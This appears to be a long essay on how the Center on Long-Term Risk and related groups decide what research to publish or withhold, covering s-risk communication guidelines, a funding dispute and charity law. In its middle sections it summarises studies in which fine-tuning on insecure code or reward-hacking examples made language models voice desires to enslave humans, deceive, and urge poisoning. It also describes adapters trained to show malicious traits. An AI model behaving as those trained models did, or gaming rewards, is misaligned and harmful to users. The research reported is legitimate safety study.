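The unilateralist's curse arises even when individual estimates are right on average. A shared tendency to expect too much harm would weaken the curse and make the veto problem worse. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023) looked for such a tendency in two studies, with a total of 1,865 American adults, whose hypotheses and analyses they had registered in advance.

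In the first study, 983 people read short accounts of six potentially controversial findings in behavioural science. Five came from published papers, including one that found children of same-sex parents fare no worse than others and one that found no racial discrimination in police shootings. Clark and colleagues invented the sixth, which portrayed either liberals or conservatives as intolerant. Each finding came with about ten possible reactions, some harmful, such as taking child sexual abuse less seriously, and others helpful, such as paying for programmes to help the people concerned. A third of the participants said which reactions they would support themselves, and the rest estimated what percentage of American adults would support each one. Clark and colleagues then compared these estimates with the actual percentages in the first group.

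People overestimated support for the harmful reactions to all six findings by 0.56 to 0.97 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as medium to large effects. They also underestimated support for the helpful reactions by 0.23 to 0.50 standard deviations. People who overestimated harm more were somewhat more likely to agree that some science is too dangerous and should be censored.

The second study, with 882 people and three of the findings, tested whether participants were only hiding their own harmful opinions or exaggerating other people's to make a point. One group believed that its votes would direct real donations to each cause, and the other could win $100 for the most accurate estimates. People still overestimated the harmful reactions, by 0.42 to 0.72 standard deviations, so careless or insincere answers probably don't fully explain the error.

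These results are good evidence about how ordinary Americans expect other Americans to react to social science, but much weaker evidence about s-risk researchers. The participants were not experts, and Clark and colleagues did not test editors or reviewers. Clark says in an Association for Psychological Science article, *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, that she would like to study them next. The studies also measured what people said they would support, not what they did, and lacked a comparison group of people who hadn't read the findings, so they cannot show whether reading a finding makes anyone more harmful.

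The kind of harm also differs, because participants estimated how common a reaction would be among the public, whereas EAF worried about a very rare reader who might do something extreme. Someone could overestimate the share of people who react badly and still underestimate the danger from one person in ten million. The studies provide even less evidence about an AI system that uses a paper to make threats. Clark and colleagues note that very unlikely harms can have catastrophic effects.

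Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists win honours by being first and original. This gives an author a motive to think a text safe to publish. The author may therefore underestimate the risk, while a worried colleague may overestimate it, which is a reason to ask both.

If reviewers did share the public's tendency, voting would not remove it. If five reviewers each independently blocked a harmless text 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote would block it 32 per cent of the time, and a rule that let any one reviewer veto would block it 92 per cent of the time. It would be better to write down the expected harm before each decision and later compare it with what happened. That would work for published texts that caused ordinary trouble, but not for disasters so rare that nobody expects to see one.

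### The model that CLR planned

In their 2022 review, Center on Long-Term Risk staff wrote that Tristan Cook would continue his strategic modelling in 2023 on topics such as the spread of information hazards. Such a model might have helped with p by estimating how quickly an idea spreads and how soon someone else is likely to find it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not appear to have published such a model. Its *Research* page lists 139 outputs from 2009 to 2026, and none of the descriptions fits. Its shorter *Publications* page lists two pieces by Cook, both from 2022: a model of how likely humanity is to meet alien civilisations, and one of when funders should spend money on AI safety. Clifton, then CLR's executive director, does not mention the planned model in his review of 2023. As of spring 2025, the latest research post on Cook's EA Forum profile was a short January 2023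 piece on small donations.

Cook may never have had time to build the model, since he moved from research to running CLR's community building and is now listed as managing director on its *Team* page. He may also have built it only for internal use. The main purpose of his 2022 reports was to inform CLR's own priorities, although CLR did publish them. CLR may instead have judged the model too sensitive to release, but nothing in its public account of Cook's work suggests this. Clifton says that most of CLR's 2023 work on commitment races, in which AI systems rush to commit to a threat or demand before their rivals do, is not public, but he doesn't say whether that includes the planned modelling.

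## What do they publish, and what do they share only in private?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not publish a list of the work it has withheld, so outsiders have to reconstruct its practice from annual reviews, plans and the research list on its website, all written by its own staff. These documents show fairly well what CLR published and whom it talked to. They give much less detail about what it withheld, and often give no reason for withholding it.

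### What CLR has published since 2019

In August 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed 139 research outputs on its website. A later version of the list, on the Center's *Research* page, has 140. The table counts the later version's entries for each year since 2019.

| Year | Outputs listed | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | A post on commitment races between AI systems |
| 2020 | 11 | An essay on the long-term risks from malevolent rulers |
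| 2021 | 12 | A paper on AI systems that disagree about norms |
| 2022 | 9 | A series on when technical work can reduce AI conflict |
| 2023 | 5 | A post on making AI systems less likely to be spiteful |
| 2024 | 7 | An agenda for measuring dangerous traits in AI systems |
| 2025 | 8 | The first paper on "emergent misalignment" |
| 2026 | 15 | The agenda on safe Pareto improvements |

These numbers are crude. A blog post counts as much as a paper in *Nature*, the 2022 figure includes both a series of posts and its separate instalments, and the 2026 figure may still grow. They also don't measure what share of its work CLR published, because nobody outside CLR knows how much it wrote. The low 2023 figure coincides with CLR's budget cut, which explains it at least as well as greater caution would.

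CLR wrote more freely about suffering in its early years. The list has 21 entries for 2017, including an FAQ on s-risks and a post based on a talk about them at an effective altruism conference in Boston. Many of the early pieces are about ethics. Only one piece since 2019 is labelled as ethics, a 2020 post that opens a sequence on moral anti-realism. This fits CLR's account that it cut back its public moral advocacy.

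However, the list still includes subjects that might interest a malicious reader. Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay discusses dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. A 2024 overview of how people could misuse advanced AI considers which weapons technologies look most dangerous in the near term. CLR evidently does not avoid whole subjects just because someone might misuse them, so anything it withholds must be particular results or ways of presenting them.

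### What only chosen readers see

The Center on Long-Term Risk writes in its history that in 2017 it began sharing its work with other researchers concerned with the long-term future, and that this culminated in a series of workshops in 2019. By 2021 its staff had built game-theoretic models of conflict for internal use. They expected the models to help them explain the subject to AI companies and to researchers new to it, and said some fruitful conversations had already followed.

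The 2022 review has the fullest account of private sharing. Jesse Clifton's team, which studied the causes of conflict between AI systems, reported that it had not shared a "significant majority" of that year's research with its target audiences. It had published one summary of its thinking on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, and had sent internal documents to individual outsiders. The public summary drew little response, but some outside researchers who read drafts of it gave positive feedback. Advice from individual alignment researchers also led the team to shift its attention to other topics. A small group has a reason to circulate drafts privately even when they pose no hazard, because it can learn more from a few suitable readers than from a public post.

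Most of CLR's private contact is conversation. Its staff held more than 70 individual calls and meetings in 2021 and about twice as many in 2022. They thought perhaps five to ten of the people they spoke to in 2022 could become really valuable members of their community. CLR also had nine summer research fellows in 2022. It does not describe what fellows or retreat participants may read. Someone who works there for a summer presumably sees much more than a visitor to the website, and former fellows have taken what they learned to other research groups and grantmakers.

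Surrogate goals, decoy goals meant to draw threats away from what matters, began as unpublished work and later became public. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working there. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a more rigorous and general version at a computer science conference in 2021. CLR says that much of the thinking behind that paper dates from before 2019. It adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher outside CLR, independently considered a similar idea. Something like surrogate goals would therefore probably have appeared even if CLR had kept them private.

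The second example is advice for the people who supervise AI training. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was writing material for a hypothetical "overseer's manual" on how AI systems should cooperate. In 2025 its staff condensed earlier internal work on an overseer's manual to share with collaborators who study acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each act on what they expect the other to do. CLR says this included a post on ways in which AI systems might need to be "wiser" to avoid serious mistakes in such trade. If this is the same manual, part of it took about three years to reach readers outside CLR, and the condensed versions may leave out much of the reasoning.

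### Unfinished, unwritten or withheld

A document may go unpublished because it is dangerous, unfinished or of no interest to anyone else. CLR's stated reasons vary from one piece of work to another.

| Work that was not public | Reason CLR gave |
|---|---|
| "Much" of its research in 2021 and 2022 | Raising the salience of s-risks could do harm |
| Most of the conflict team's research in 2022 | Much of it was unfinished |
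| Many ideas of two researchers in 2022 | They had not written them up |
| Experiments on spitefulness in 2025 | None, only that they were "not yet published" |
| Much research on when to intervene, 2025 | None, though it mainly supported CLR's other work |
| A test of AI research skills in 2026 | It might help to make AI systems more capable in general |

Only two of these entries give a hazard as the reason. The salience argument in the first row covers the most work, but CLR never applied it to a particular document. In its 2022 review, CLR used the same footnote about salience twice to explain why it could not give an informative public review. The footnote appears beside the question of whether the conflict team had made progress, and again beside the same question about CLR's other researchers. In the main text, CLR explained that the conflict team's unshared research was largely work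 in progress. Both explanations can be true, but CLR did not say how much work each covered, and a reader cannot work it out.

The conflict team planned to summarise the results of its unfinished work for selected outsiders, and to post them online or submit them for academic publication "in some cases". Some of the finished work would therefore have gone only to those selected readers. CLR did not explain how it would decide which results to publish.

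The test in the last row is the clearest recent case of an organisation withholding work because it could be harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads this research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that shows which research tasks an AI system can handle. If a company trained a model on these problems, the model might get better at abstract reasoning in general, which has uses that CLR would not want to speed up. DiGiovanni therefore writes that the default plan "for now" is to keep the benchmark for internal use and not offer it to AI companies for training.

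This reason is much easier to assess than the salience argument because it identifies what is being withheld and what an AI company might do with it. It also leaves room to change the decision later. An outsider who hasn't seen the problems can still disagree, perhaps because AI companies already have plenty of material for training models to reason. Stating the hazard this precisely doesn't seem to have revealed anything dangerous. The case doesn't concern the salience of s-risks, so it doesn't show whether CLR still holds the view it expressed in 2022.

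Lack of staff, rather than a decision to withhold hazardous material, plausibly explains why much of the remaining work is unpublished. After staff left in 2025, CLR planned to hire a researcher to ensure continuity in its work on when to intervene. Work that exists only in internal notes or in someone's memory is easily lost when staff leave.

### The turn to public agendas

The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to put most of its 2025 research effort into an "externally legible empirical agenda", meaning experiments on language models that outsiders could understand and judge. Its reasons were that the work would build relevant expertise and create chances to collaborate with AI companies and other safety researchers. It chose to study the characters that models take on over two other candidate topics: the behaviour of models in long interactions with one another, and the use of AI systems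 for strategy research.

The 2025 plan increased the share of effort that went into publishable experiments, but CLR already had a public agenda for experiments. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) proposed identifying properties that would make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks, designing ways to measure them, and applying the measurements to current models. CLR now marks that agenda as superseded.

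The new agenda builds on emergent misalignment, a phenomenon that CLR researchers and their co-authors reported in 2025. They further trained existing language models on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws without telling the user. In unrelated conversations, the models' answers then included claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and deception. A later version in *Nature* reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the team changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

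The *Model Persona Research Agenda* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suggests that models, during their initial training on huge amounts of text, pick up bundles of traits that tend to go together in people and fictional characters. Further training on one trait can strengthen the whole bundle, so a model that learns to sabotage code may also pick up other habits of a malicious character. CLR worries most about traits that would motivate an AI system to cause harm for its own sake, such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. CLR's earlier work concentrated on suffering that results from conflict, but the new agenda also covers AI systems that want to cause suffering for other reasons.

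The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is open about its motive, and its agenda begins by stating its mission of reducing the risk of astronomical suffering (s-risks). The abstracts of the emergent misalignment papers do not mention suffering on that scale, and their findings matter to anyone who wants AI systems to behave as intended. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, CLR staff argue that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both s-risks and extinction risks, and say they want to share their broader strategy and plans. This experimental work lets CLR be open about most of what it does while drawing little attention to s-risks. CLR has not given this as a reason for choosing the topic, and the reasons it did give concern expertise and access.

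In April 2026 CLR published its other agenda, on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off. The agenda came out of a February workshop where people from outside CLR commented on proposals for AI companies. It discusses conflict between AI systems quite openly. In one example, two systems each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done, leaving them with incompatible demands that neither can withdraw. In another, a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even though that would make threats against it less damaging.

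Readers could learn from these examples how AI conflicts start, but early publication also gives developers time to avoid the mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk announced an open four-week online course on the subject for August 2026 and told applicants that they needed no previous contact with its research. In 2022, caution had limited its outreach.

CLR's new openness doesn't extend to all its research. All 15 outputs it lists for 2026 belong to one of the two agendas, compared with six of eight in 2025 and two of seven in 2024. None of the 2026 outputs concerns which s-risks matter most or when it is wise to intervene (which CLR calls "strategic readiness"). Taylor (2025) explains in *Summer Update 2025* that many intuitive measures against s-risks can backfire, and that research on strategic readiness is meant to show which ones help and when to use them. CLR has released only a summary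 of some of this work, so outsiders can read in detail what it is doing but can see only part of the argument for doing it.

### Malicious models and the data behind them

Research on malicious traits raises the question of what to do with the models, because a team has to produce a badly behaved model before it can study one. Some methods of preventing these traits also require producing them. In 2026 CLR researchers described "inoculation adapters", small add-ons that they deliberately train to display an undesirable trait. They attach the add-on while teaching the model something useful, so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself, and remove it before anyone uses the model. This leaves them with what is, in effect, a component for making a model behave badly.

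CLR's persona agenda contains no policy on releasing models, add-ons or training data, and practice so far seems to vary by project. For the original emergent misalignment paper, the team put its code and training datasets in a public GitHub repository. It could not have released its most strongly affected model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, because OpenAI's models are fine-tuned through the company's service and users never receive the resulting model. Anyone with the data can repeat the training on open models such as Qwen.

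Someone who wanted to train a malicious model would hardly need CLR's data after reading the published descriptions. The abstract of *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) describes a set of over a thousand examples in which a model cheats on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple computer functions. After training on them, GPT-4.1 fantasised about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. A CLR summer fellow obtained a milder version of the effect by training a model to express unpopular taste in music and architecture, after which it gave misaligned answers about 16 per cent of the time. Because the descriptions already reveal so much, openness probably adds little risk here, and the warning helps developers who might otherwise produce such a model by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up work, and Anthropic found that a related method, inoculation prompting,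 prevents some of this misbehaviour.

The experiments on spitefulness, which the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute helped to fund, are an exception. CLR had not published them by December 2025, and nothing on the 2026 list describes them. The results may have been inconclusive, or the people who produced them may have left. CLR may also have decided that a method for producing spite is more dangerous than one for producing insecure code. It had discussed spitefulness in AI systems openly in 2023, so if it is withholding anything, it is the results, not the idea. In mid-2026 CLR announced that it would narrow its persona research to malevolent traits and publish a new agenda, which would be a natural place to say what it intends to release.

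CLR shares some of its bargaining research only with collaborators. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) publicly explains how he tests whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, then offers access to a private code repository to anyone who wants to work on the next steps. CLR's agenda proposes giving the results to safety teams at AI companies. DiGiovanni worries that a company might overreact, for example by making its models slow to commit to anything, including commitments that would prevent a conflict, so he concentrates on narrow, unambiguous mistakes. He doesn't say whether this is why the repository is private, and keeping unfinished code private is ordinary practice.

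### Who decides

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not appear to have published a procedure for publication review. Its transparency page, updated in October 2026, covers its legal status, purposes, funders, budgets and annual reviews, but not who checks drafts for hazards, what standard they apply or how an author can appeal. The closest thing to a public rule is the set of communication guidelines from 2019, which mainly concern wording. In 2021 CLR extended its commitment to them until at least the end of 2022.

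CLR may have an internal procedure for reviewing publications. It has internal policies on other matters, and in a 2022 review it admitted that it had not checked them all systematically because it lacked the staff. In the same review it listed its board's duties, which included choosing the leadership and holding it to account, advising on strategy and resolving internal conflicts, but not approving publications. The board then had five members, including Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS).

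In practice the researchers who lead each area probably have the most influence. In 2022 three research leads set priorities for themselves and anyone on their teams, and DiGiovanni writes in the 2026 agenda that the benchmark will stay internal by default. He also thanks eight people, and the AI model Claude, for comments on the draft, and names seven people who had a large part in developing the agenda. Some of these people, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, worked outside CLR, so a CLR author can consult quite widely before publishing. Those readers may have looked only for mistakes in the argument, though, and DiGiovanni notes that they do not necessarily endorse it in full.

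CLR also asks outside researchers for feedback on drafts and submits papers to journals and conferences. Referees judge whether a paper is correct and interesting, but they see only what the author has decided to release, so they cannot tell CLR whether it was right to keep something back.

An informal system has some advantages in an organisation this small. A researcher can ask a colleague across the room, and a formal committee would consist of much the same people. But without a record of the decisions, nobody can check whether CLR treated similar texts alike, or whether the harms it feared were realistic. A short public description of the procedure, with the number of texts CLR withheld or changed each year, would give outsiders some of this information and reveal very little about the texts.

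### What charity law asks of CLR

CLR is a registered charity in England and Wales, which limits how secretive it can be. A charity may have only charitable purposes, and these must benefit the public. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), a case about a trust set up by Amnesty International, Mr Justice Slade explained that for research to count as charitable, the subject must be useful to study, the researchers must intend to pass on the knowledge they gain, and the public or a sufficiently important section of it must benefit.

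The Charity Commission, which registers and regulates charities in England and Wales, expects a research charity to make the useful results of its work available to the public and to others who can use them. Research that mainly serves private or commercial interests does not qualify as charitable. The Commission also tells trustees that any harm from a charity's purpose must not outweigh the benefit.

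The constitution of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a similar requirement, which CLR set out on an earlier transparency page, dated December 2021. Under the constitution, CLR's main purpose is to advance education about emerging technologies such as AI, partly by conducting research and "publishing the useful results thereof to the general public". The stated aim is to improve public understanding of the potential benefits and risks of such technologies.

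This leaves CLR considerable discretion. The constitution refers to useful results, so CLR need not release every draft, and neither the constitution nor the 1982 judgment sets a deadline for publication. Trustees could also argue that releasing a text that would help people make threats does the public more harm than good, and the Commission's concern with harm supports that argument. Some of CLR's private activities count towards its purpose in their own right, since the constitution lists grants, coaching, research retreats and workshops as ways to advance education. It also allows CLR to pursue other charitable purposes.

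This discretion has limits. If CLR permanently kept most of its finished and useful research among its own staff and a few friends, it would be hard to see how the public benefited. The 2022 figure doesn't show that this happened, because much of the research was unfinished and CLR planned to share it later. The legal test also covers the charity's purpose and work as a whole, so a steady output of public papers makes it easier to justify keeping a few others private. Giving research only to AI companies would be harder to justify, because CLR would have to show that the public benefits, for instance through safer AI systems, and that any advantage to the companies is incidental.

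The salience argument is harder to reconcile with the constitution than the concern about misuse. CLR's charitable aim is to improve public understanding of technological risks, but in its 2021 and 2022 reviews it said that making people think more about the risks it mainly studies could be harmful. The constitution doesn't mention s-risks, however, so a paper on how language models acquire malicious traits serves this aim by improving public understanding of a risk from AI, even if its readers never hear about astronomical suffering. The turn to public agendas has therefore made it easier for CLR to meet its stated purpose, whatever its reasons for the change.

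CLR's promises about transparency have also become more modest. The older page begins by committing CLR to being "as transparent as possible" and to learning from mistakes, and it includes a link for anonymous feedback. The October 2026 version has neither the commitment nor the link, but it still gives the budgets and reviews for past years, so the practical difference may be small. The older promise was about CLR's activities, and an organisation can report its activities fully while keeping some of its research private.

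### CRS and independent authors

CRS seems to work more openly, though it has written little about when it would withhold a text. Much of its output is books and essays on ethics and on strategies for reducing suffering, and these benefit from a wide readership. CRS doesn't run experiments on language models or build tests that a company could train on, so it has less of the kind of material that CLR now keeps private.

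Brian Tomasik, whom CLR credits with much of the pioneering thinking on s-risks, was publishing on the subject before CLR existed. His essays are on his own website, and CLR's list includes several of them. In a 2011 essay he argues that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. He recommends reducing the risks of astronomical suffering without opposing other people's hopes of interstellar travel, and making sure that an intergalactic future goes well if it happens. In *Against Wishful Thinking* (2013) he criticises people who expect humanity's future to reduce more suffering than it creates, and warns that this optimism may do net harm.

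CLR still lists these essays, although they state the pessimism that the Effective Altruism Foundation later feared might encourage a violent reader. Taking them down would achieve little while the originals remain on Tomasik's site. The 2011 essay, written years before anyone wrote guidelines on the matter, shows that an author can reach a bleak conclusion and still ask readers to respect people who disagree.

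Tomasik does not appear to have set out a general policy on disclosure. The early essay on CLR's list that comes closest, from 2013, warns that fast technological progress may create very powerful tools, especially AI, before society has worked out how to use them well. Because that argument is about the order in which knowledge arrives, it could justify delaying a technical result that speeds up AI development. It gives no reason to withhold an essay on ethics, and might even be a reason to publish one sooner. CLR's decision about its benchmark follows much the same reasoning.

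CLR has little control over what independent authors publish. It funds some of them through grants, including ten in 2022, for purposes ranging from degree scholarships to research on whether moral uncertainty should affect the priority of s-risks. CLR's account of these grants mentions no conditions on publication. A researcher who disagreed with CLR's caution could start a website, as Tomasik did, or write a book, as Baumann did. CLR can keep its own results private, but the general ideas about s-risks were public long before it began to worry about their salience.

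## What did the 2019 communication guidelines ask, and why were they disputed?

CLR cannot decide what independent authors publish, but in 2019 its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), tried to influence how they wrote. Four people at EAF drew up guidelines for discussing suffering in the long-term future and sent them to the most active authors in the field. Nick Beckstead of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote a companion text for people who hope for a flourishing future. In July Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000. In October Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked at EAF's research institute, published an essay asking whether the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views.

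### What EAF asked of authors

Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus first wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* in March 2019, and the most quoted version dates from 10 September that year. They encourage authors to follow the guidelines in all public communication, from personal blogs, social media and meetups to books and scholarly publications. They say that the spirit of the guidelines matters more than the letter, and that they do not presume to speak for everyone who holds suffering-focused views.

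The first of their four recommendations is to make readers less likely to come away thinking about causing human extinction. It is aimed at the rare reader who might act alone on pessimistic beliefs. Before publishing, authors should ask whether a reader could conclude that extinction would be a good idea, or that it would be good to obstruct people trying to prevent it. They should also consider what might happen if other people repeat the idea inaccurately. The guidelines treat material as especially risky if it praises attempts to cause extinction, suggests methods, or brings to mind the option of destroying the world.

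The advice from Vollmer and colleagues extends well beyond this small class of alarming texts. They also recommend, "in general", writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". If Brian Tomasik had followed this in his 2011 essay on space colonisation, he would have dropped the argument but kept his plea for respect.

The second recommendation is balance. Authors who insist on discussing fundamental questions should "go beyond academic norms" and include some of the best arguments against their own position, mentioning where appropriate how widely effective altruists accept them. On the moral questions, Vollmer and colleagues suggest reading Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, and works on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is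 right. On the factual questions, they suggest essays on why the future may be good, including one by the researcher Carl Shulman on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. They also think that, in writing about present-day suffering, saying that everyone agrees suffering is bad may be both more cooperative and more convincing than arguing for a suffering-focused theory.

Their third recommendation is to promote cooperation and compromise, for example by acknowledging that preventing extinction and ensuring a flourishing future are also ways to improve the long-term future. Vollmer and colleagues expected other writers to respond by saying more about practical ways to reduce s-risks. They said EAF was working on a new definition of s-risks, centred on the outcomes with the highest expected badness, and asked anyone planning to write on the subject to get in touch first. The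 fourth recommendation is to use vivid descriptions of suffering or dystopian futures only where they are essential to the point, and to put them in context.

A checklist turns all this into steps:

- **Before writing:** consider whether a practical topic would bring most of the benefit with less risk, whether existing texts already make the point, and whether to write together with an opponent.
- **Before publication:** imagine the least sophisticated reader, check that opposing views get a fair hearing, and consider asking for comments from people who disagree, or from Vollmer or Gloor.

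This is a voluntary form of publication review, because Vollmer and Gloor could comment on a draft but the checklist gave them no veto.

For riskier material, Vollmer and colleagues suggest sharing a Google document or PDF among researchers and keeping it off the public internet. They write that this "preserves many of the benefits without the risks". EAF did this too. According to its plans for 2020, which are on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, it gave nine internal articles and working papers to participants in its 2019 workshops, one of which included 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI. But private documents can still become public. The guidelines themselves circulated as a Google document with a request to ask Torges before sharing it further, and by November Knutsson had put long passages on his website.

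Vollmer and colleagues do not ask writers to lie or distort their views, and they want writers to choose honesty over cooperation when they can't reconcile the two. This protects writers from having to say things they do not believe, but it is less help to those deciding whether to leave out something they do believe, since keeping quiet about an opinion is not usually a lie. For example, a writer could fully follow the advice to avoid saying that the future could be bad overall without breaking the honesty rule.

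### Beckstead's companion text

*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) addresses organisations that write about longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future matters enormously. Vollmer and colleagues say that Beckstead wrote it in response to their own text. Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. So did four individuals: Bostrom, Shulman, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. EAF had also named two Oxford research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, among the organisations that Beckstead hoped to encourage. Neither is on the list of endorsers, although Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute, did so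 as an individual.

Beckstead asks these authors to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still go badly, for instance because of a conflict between AI systems. He also asks them to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to point out where their argument depends on assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that future lives will on average be good, or that the existence of many flourishing generations is very valuable. Where appropriate, they should mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, a request he puts in bold because, he says, it was especially important to EAF. He adds the conditions that the author be comfortable doing so, that the audience be open to unusual ideas, and that the author follow EAF's guidelines on the subject.

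He also asks for safeguards against extremism on his own side, because discussing matters of cosmic importance alongside consequentialism, the view that only results determine what is right, could lead readers to harmful acts. He suggests mentioning moral uncertainty, moral trade or the unilateralist's curse. Both texts contain almost the same passage rejecting violence in the name of doing good, with the same examples, which Beckstead worked out. The rule covers robbing a bank at gunpoint for a good cause, but not a charity director's lies to donors, which are wrong but not violent. Both texts ask readers to report people who advocate or pursue violence, and to do so early if someone is seriously considering it.

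Beckstead wants authors to put the truth first where cooperation conflicts with "promoting the truth". He warns that the guidelines could go wrong if authors treat ideas as more plausible than they think they are, cite work that does not deserve it, or support proposals they find unpromising. These are risks of asking people to say more, which is mainly what Beckstead does. EAF asked its readers to add the other side's arguments, but also to say less about one of their own conclusions. Much of the later dispute comes from this difference.

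### The grant

Open Philanthropy made its two-year award in July 2019 to support some of EAF's research and general operations. The $500,000 a year was about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Beckstead and Claire Zabel assessed the proposed grant. Beckstead also wrote one of the two texts and helped with the other, which EAF issued. EAF had also recommended his dissertation to its authors.

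Open Philanthropy does not mention the guidelines or attach a condition on its grant page. But it writes that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work because it believed that work on future suffering "needs to be communicated about carefully, and could be counterproductive otherwise". It describes "a major purpose of this grant" as encouraging EAF and similar grantees to put greater emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. EAF staff reviewed this statement before Open Philanthropy published it.

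In its plans for 2020, EAF also connected the guidelines with the money, citing the grant as an example of the funder interest it expected the guidelines to bring. Both EAF and the funder therefore said publicly that the way EAF communicated mattered to the funding. Neither said that EAF had to adopt the guidelines to get the grant, and no document found shows that it was conditional. The public statements are equally consistent with a private condition and with a funder that made no demand but favoured an applicant that already behaved as it wished.

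### What Knutsson saw in July

By 2019 Knutsson was a doctoral student in practical philosophy at Stockholm University, but EAF's institute still listed him on its website. Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent him both texts on 18 July, and quotes the message, in which Torges called them a "coordinated effort". They meant that EAF would promote future pessimism and s-risks less, but Torges thought both sides would gain, and he expected the discussion to improve because more widely read texts would now take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that EAF hosted in May.

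On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, a paper that a journal had just accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, adding that the publisher was already typesetting the paper, and Torges did not press him. The paper deals with a familiar objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that one should above all minimise suffering. The objection is that this theory seems to imply that one ought to destroy the world if one could. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar problem, because it seems to imply that one ought to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if that would increase total well-being.

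The request shows how the guidelines could apply to a paper that does not recommend violence. An argument that a theory implies destruction is normally a reason to reject the theory. But someone who reads only the title or abstract may take away the idea of destroying the world, the kind of misunderstanding EAF had asked authors to anticipate. A new title could have lowered that risk without changing the argument, but it would also have made the paper harder to recognise as a reply to a known objection.

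The same day, Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was not comfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his academic position, "similar to GPI's reservations". Knutsson presumes that Nick was Nick Beckstead, and GPI is evidently the Global Priorities Institute. Torges does not say which text GPI had doubts about. Knutsson agreed that his academic position was one of his reasons. On 29 July he proposed that the institute remove him from its website, which it did.

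Knutsson describes two other incidents. He had told Torges about a seminar where a philosophy professor planned to argue that it is not unreasonable to think human extinction would be good overall, and Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson does not know what Torges said, and accepts that a request to word the argument carefully would have been fine. In September someone posted a question on the EA Forum that quoted Knutsson's paper. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken to this person beforehand, and that he might have discouraged the post if it had used the phrase "world destruction".

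### What he documents and what he infers

Knutsson published his essay on 16 October 2019 and has revised it several times since. He says he does not claim to have conclusive evidence for everything in it and does not accuse anyone at EAF of bad intentions. The support for his main claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| EAF discouraged authors from promoting the view that the future will be bad overall | The text of the guidelines, and a message from Torges that Knutsson quotes |
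| EAF wanted him to consider a new title or abstract | His description of Torges's message, and a quotation from his own reply |
| People whom EAF employed or funded had to follow the guidelines | His understanding of a conversation with Torges |
| He could probably get funding if he followed them | His recollection of what someone told him |
| Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines | His understanding of a conversation with an EAF manager |
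| The grant may have served partly to silence pessimistic views | His inference from the timing, Beckstead's several roles and the refusals to answer |

The claims in the middle of the table matter most, but they are the hardest to check because they concern private conversations that he doesn't quote. The guidelines use the word "encourage", not "must", which seems to conflict with the claim that they bound employees and grant recipients, though an employer can make a recommendation binding without changing the text. His claim about the grant fits what Open Philanthropy and EAF said publicly, but he only "gathers" it from a conversation, and the manager may have been guessing about the funder's thinking.

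According to Knutsson (2019), after publishing the essay he asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, whether anyone there had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger, and whether it had done anything similar with other grantees. A communications officer replied on 5 and 8 November that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond the grant page. In a separate account, Knutsson (2019) reports asking EAF who had suggested the recommended reading and requesting the July version of the guidelines. He thought that version might have been more strongly worded, and believed EAF had revised it after he criticised it. Torges answered on 4 November that he could not share further information, and three days later that EAF was not interested in discussing the matter with him. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received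 no reply by the end of the month.

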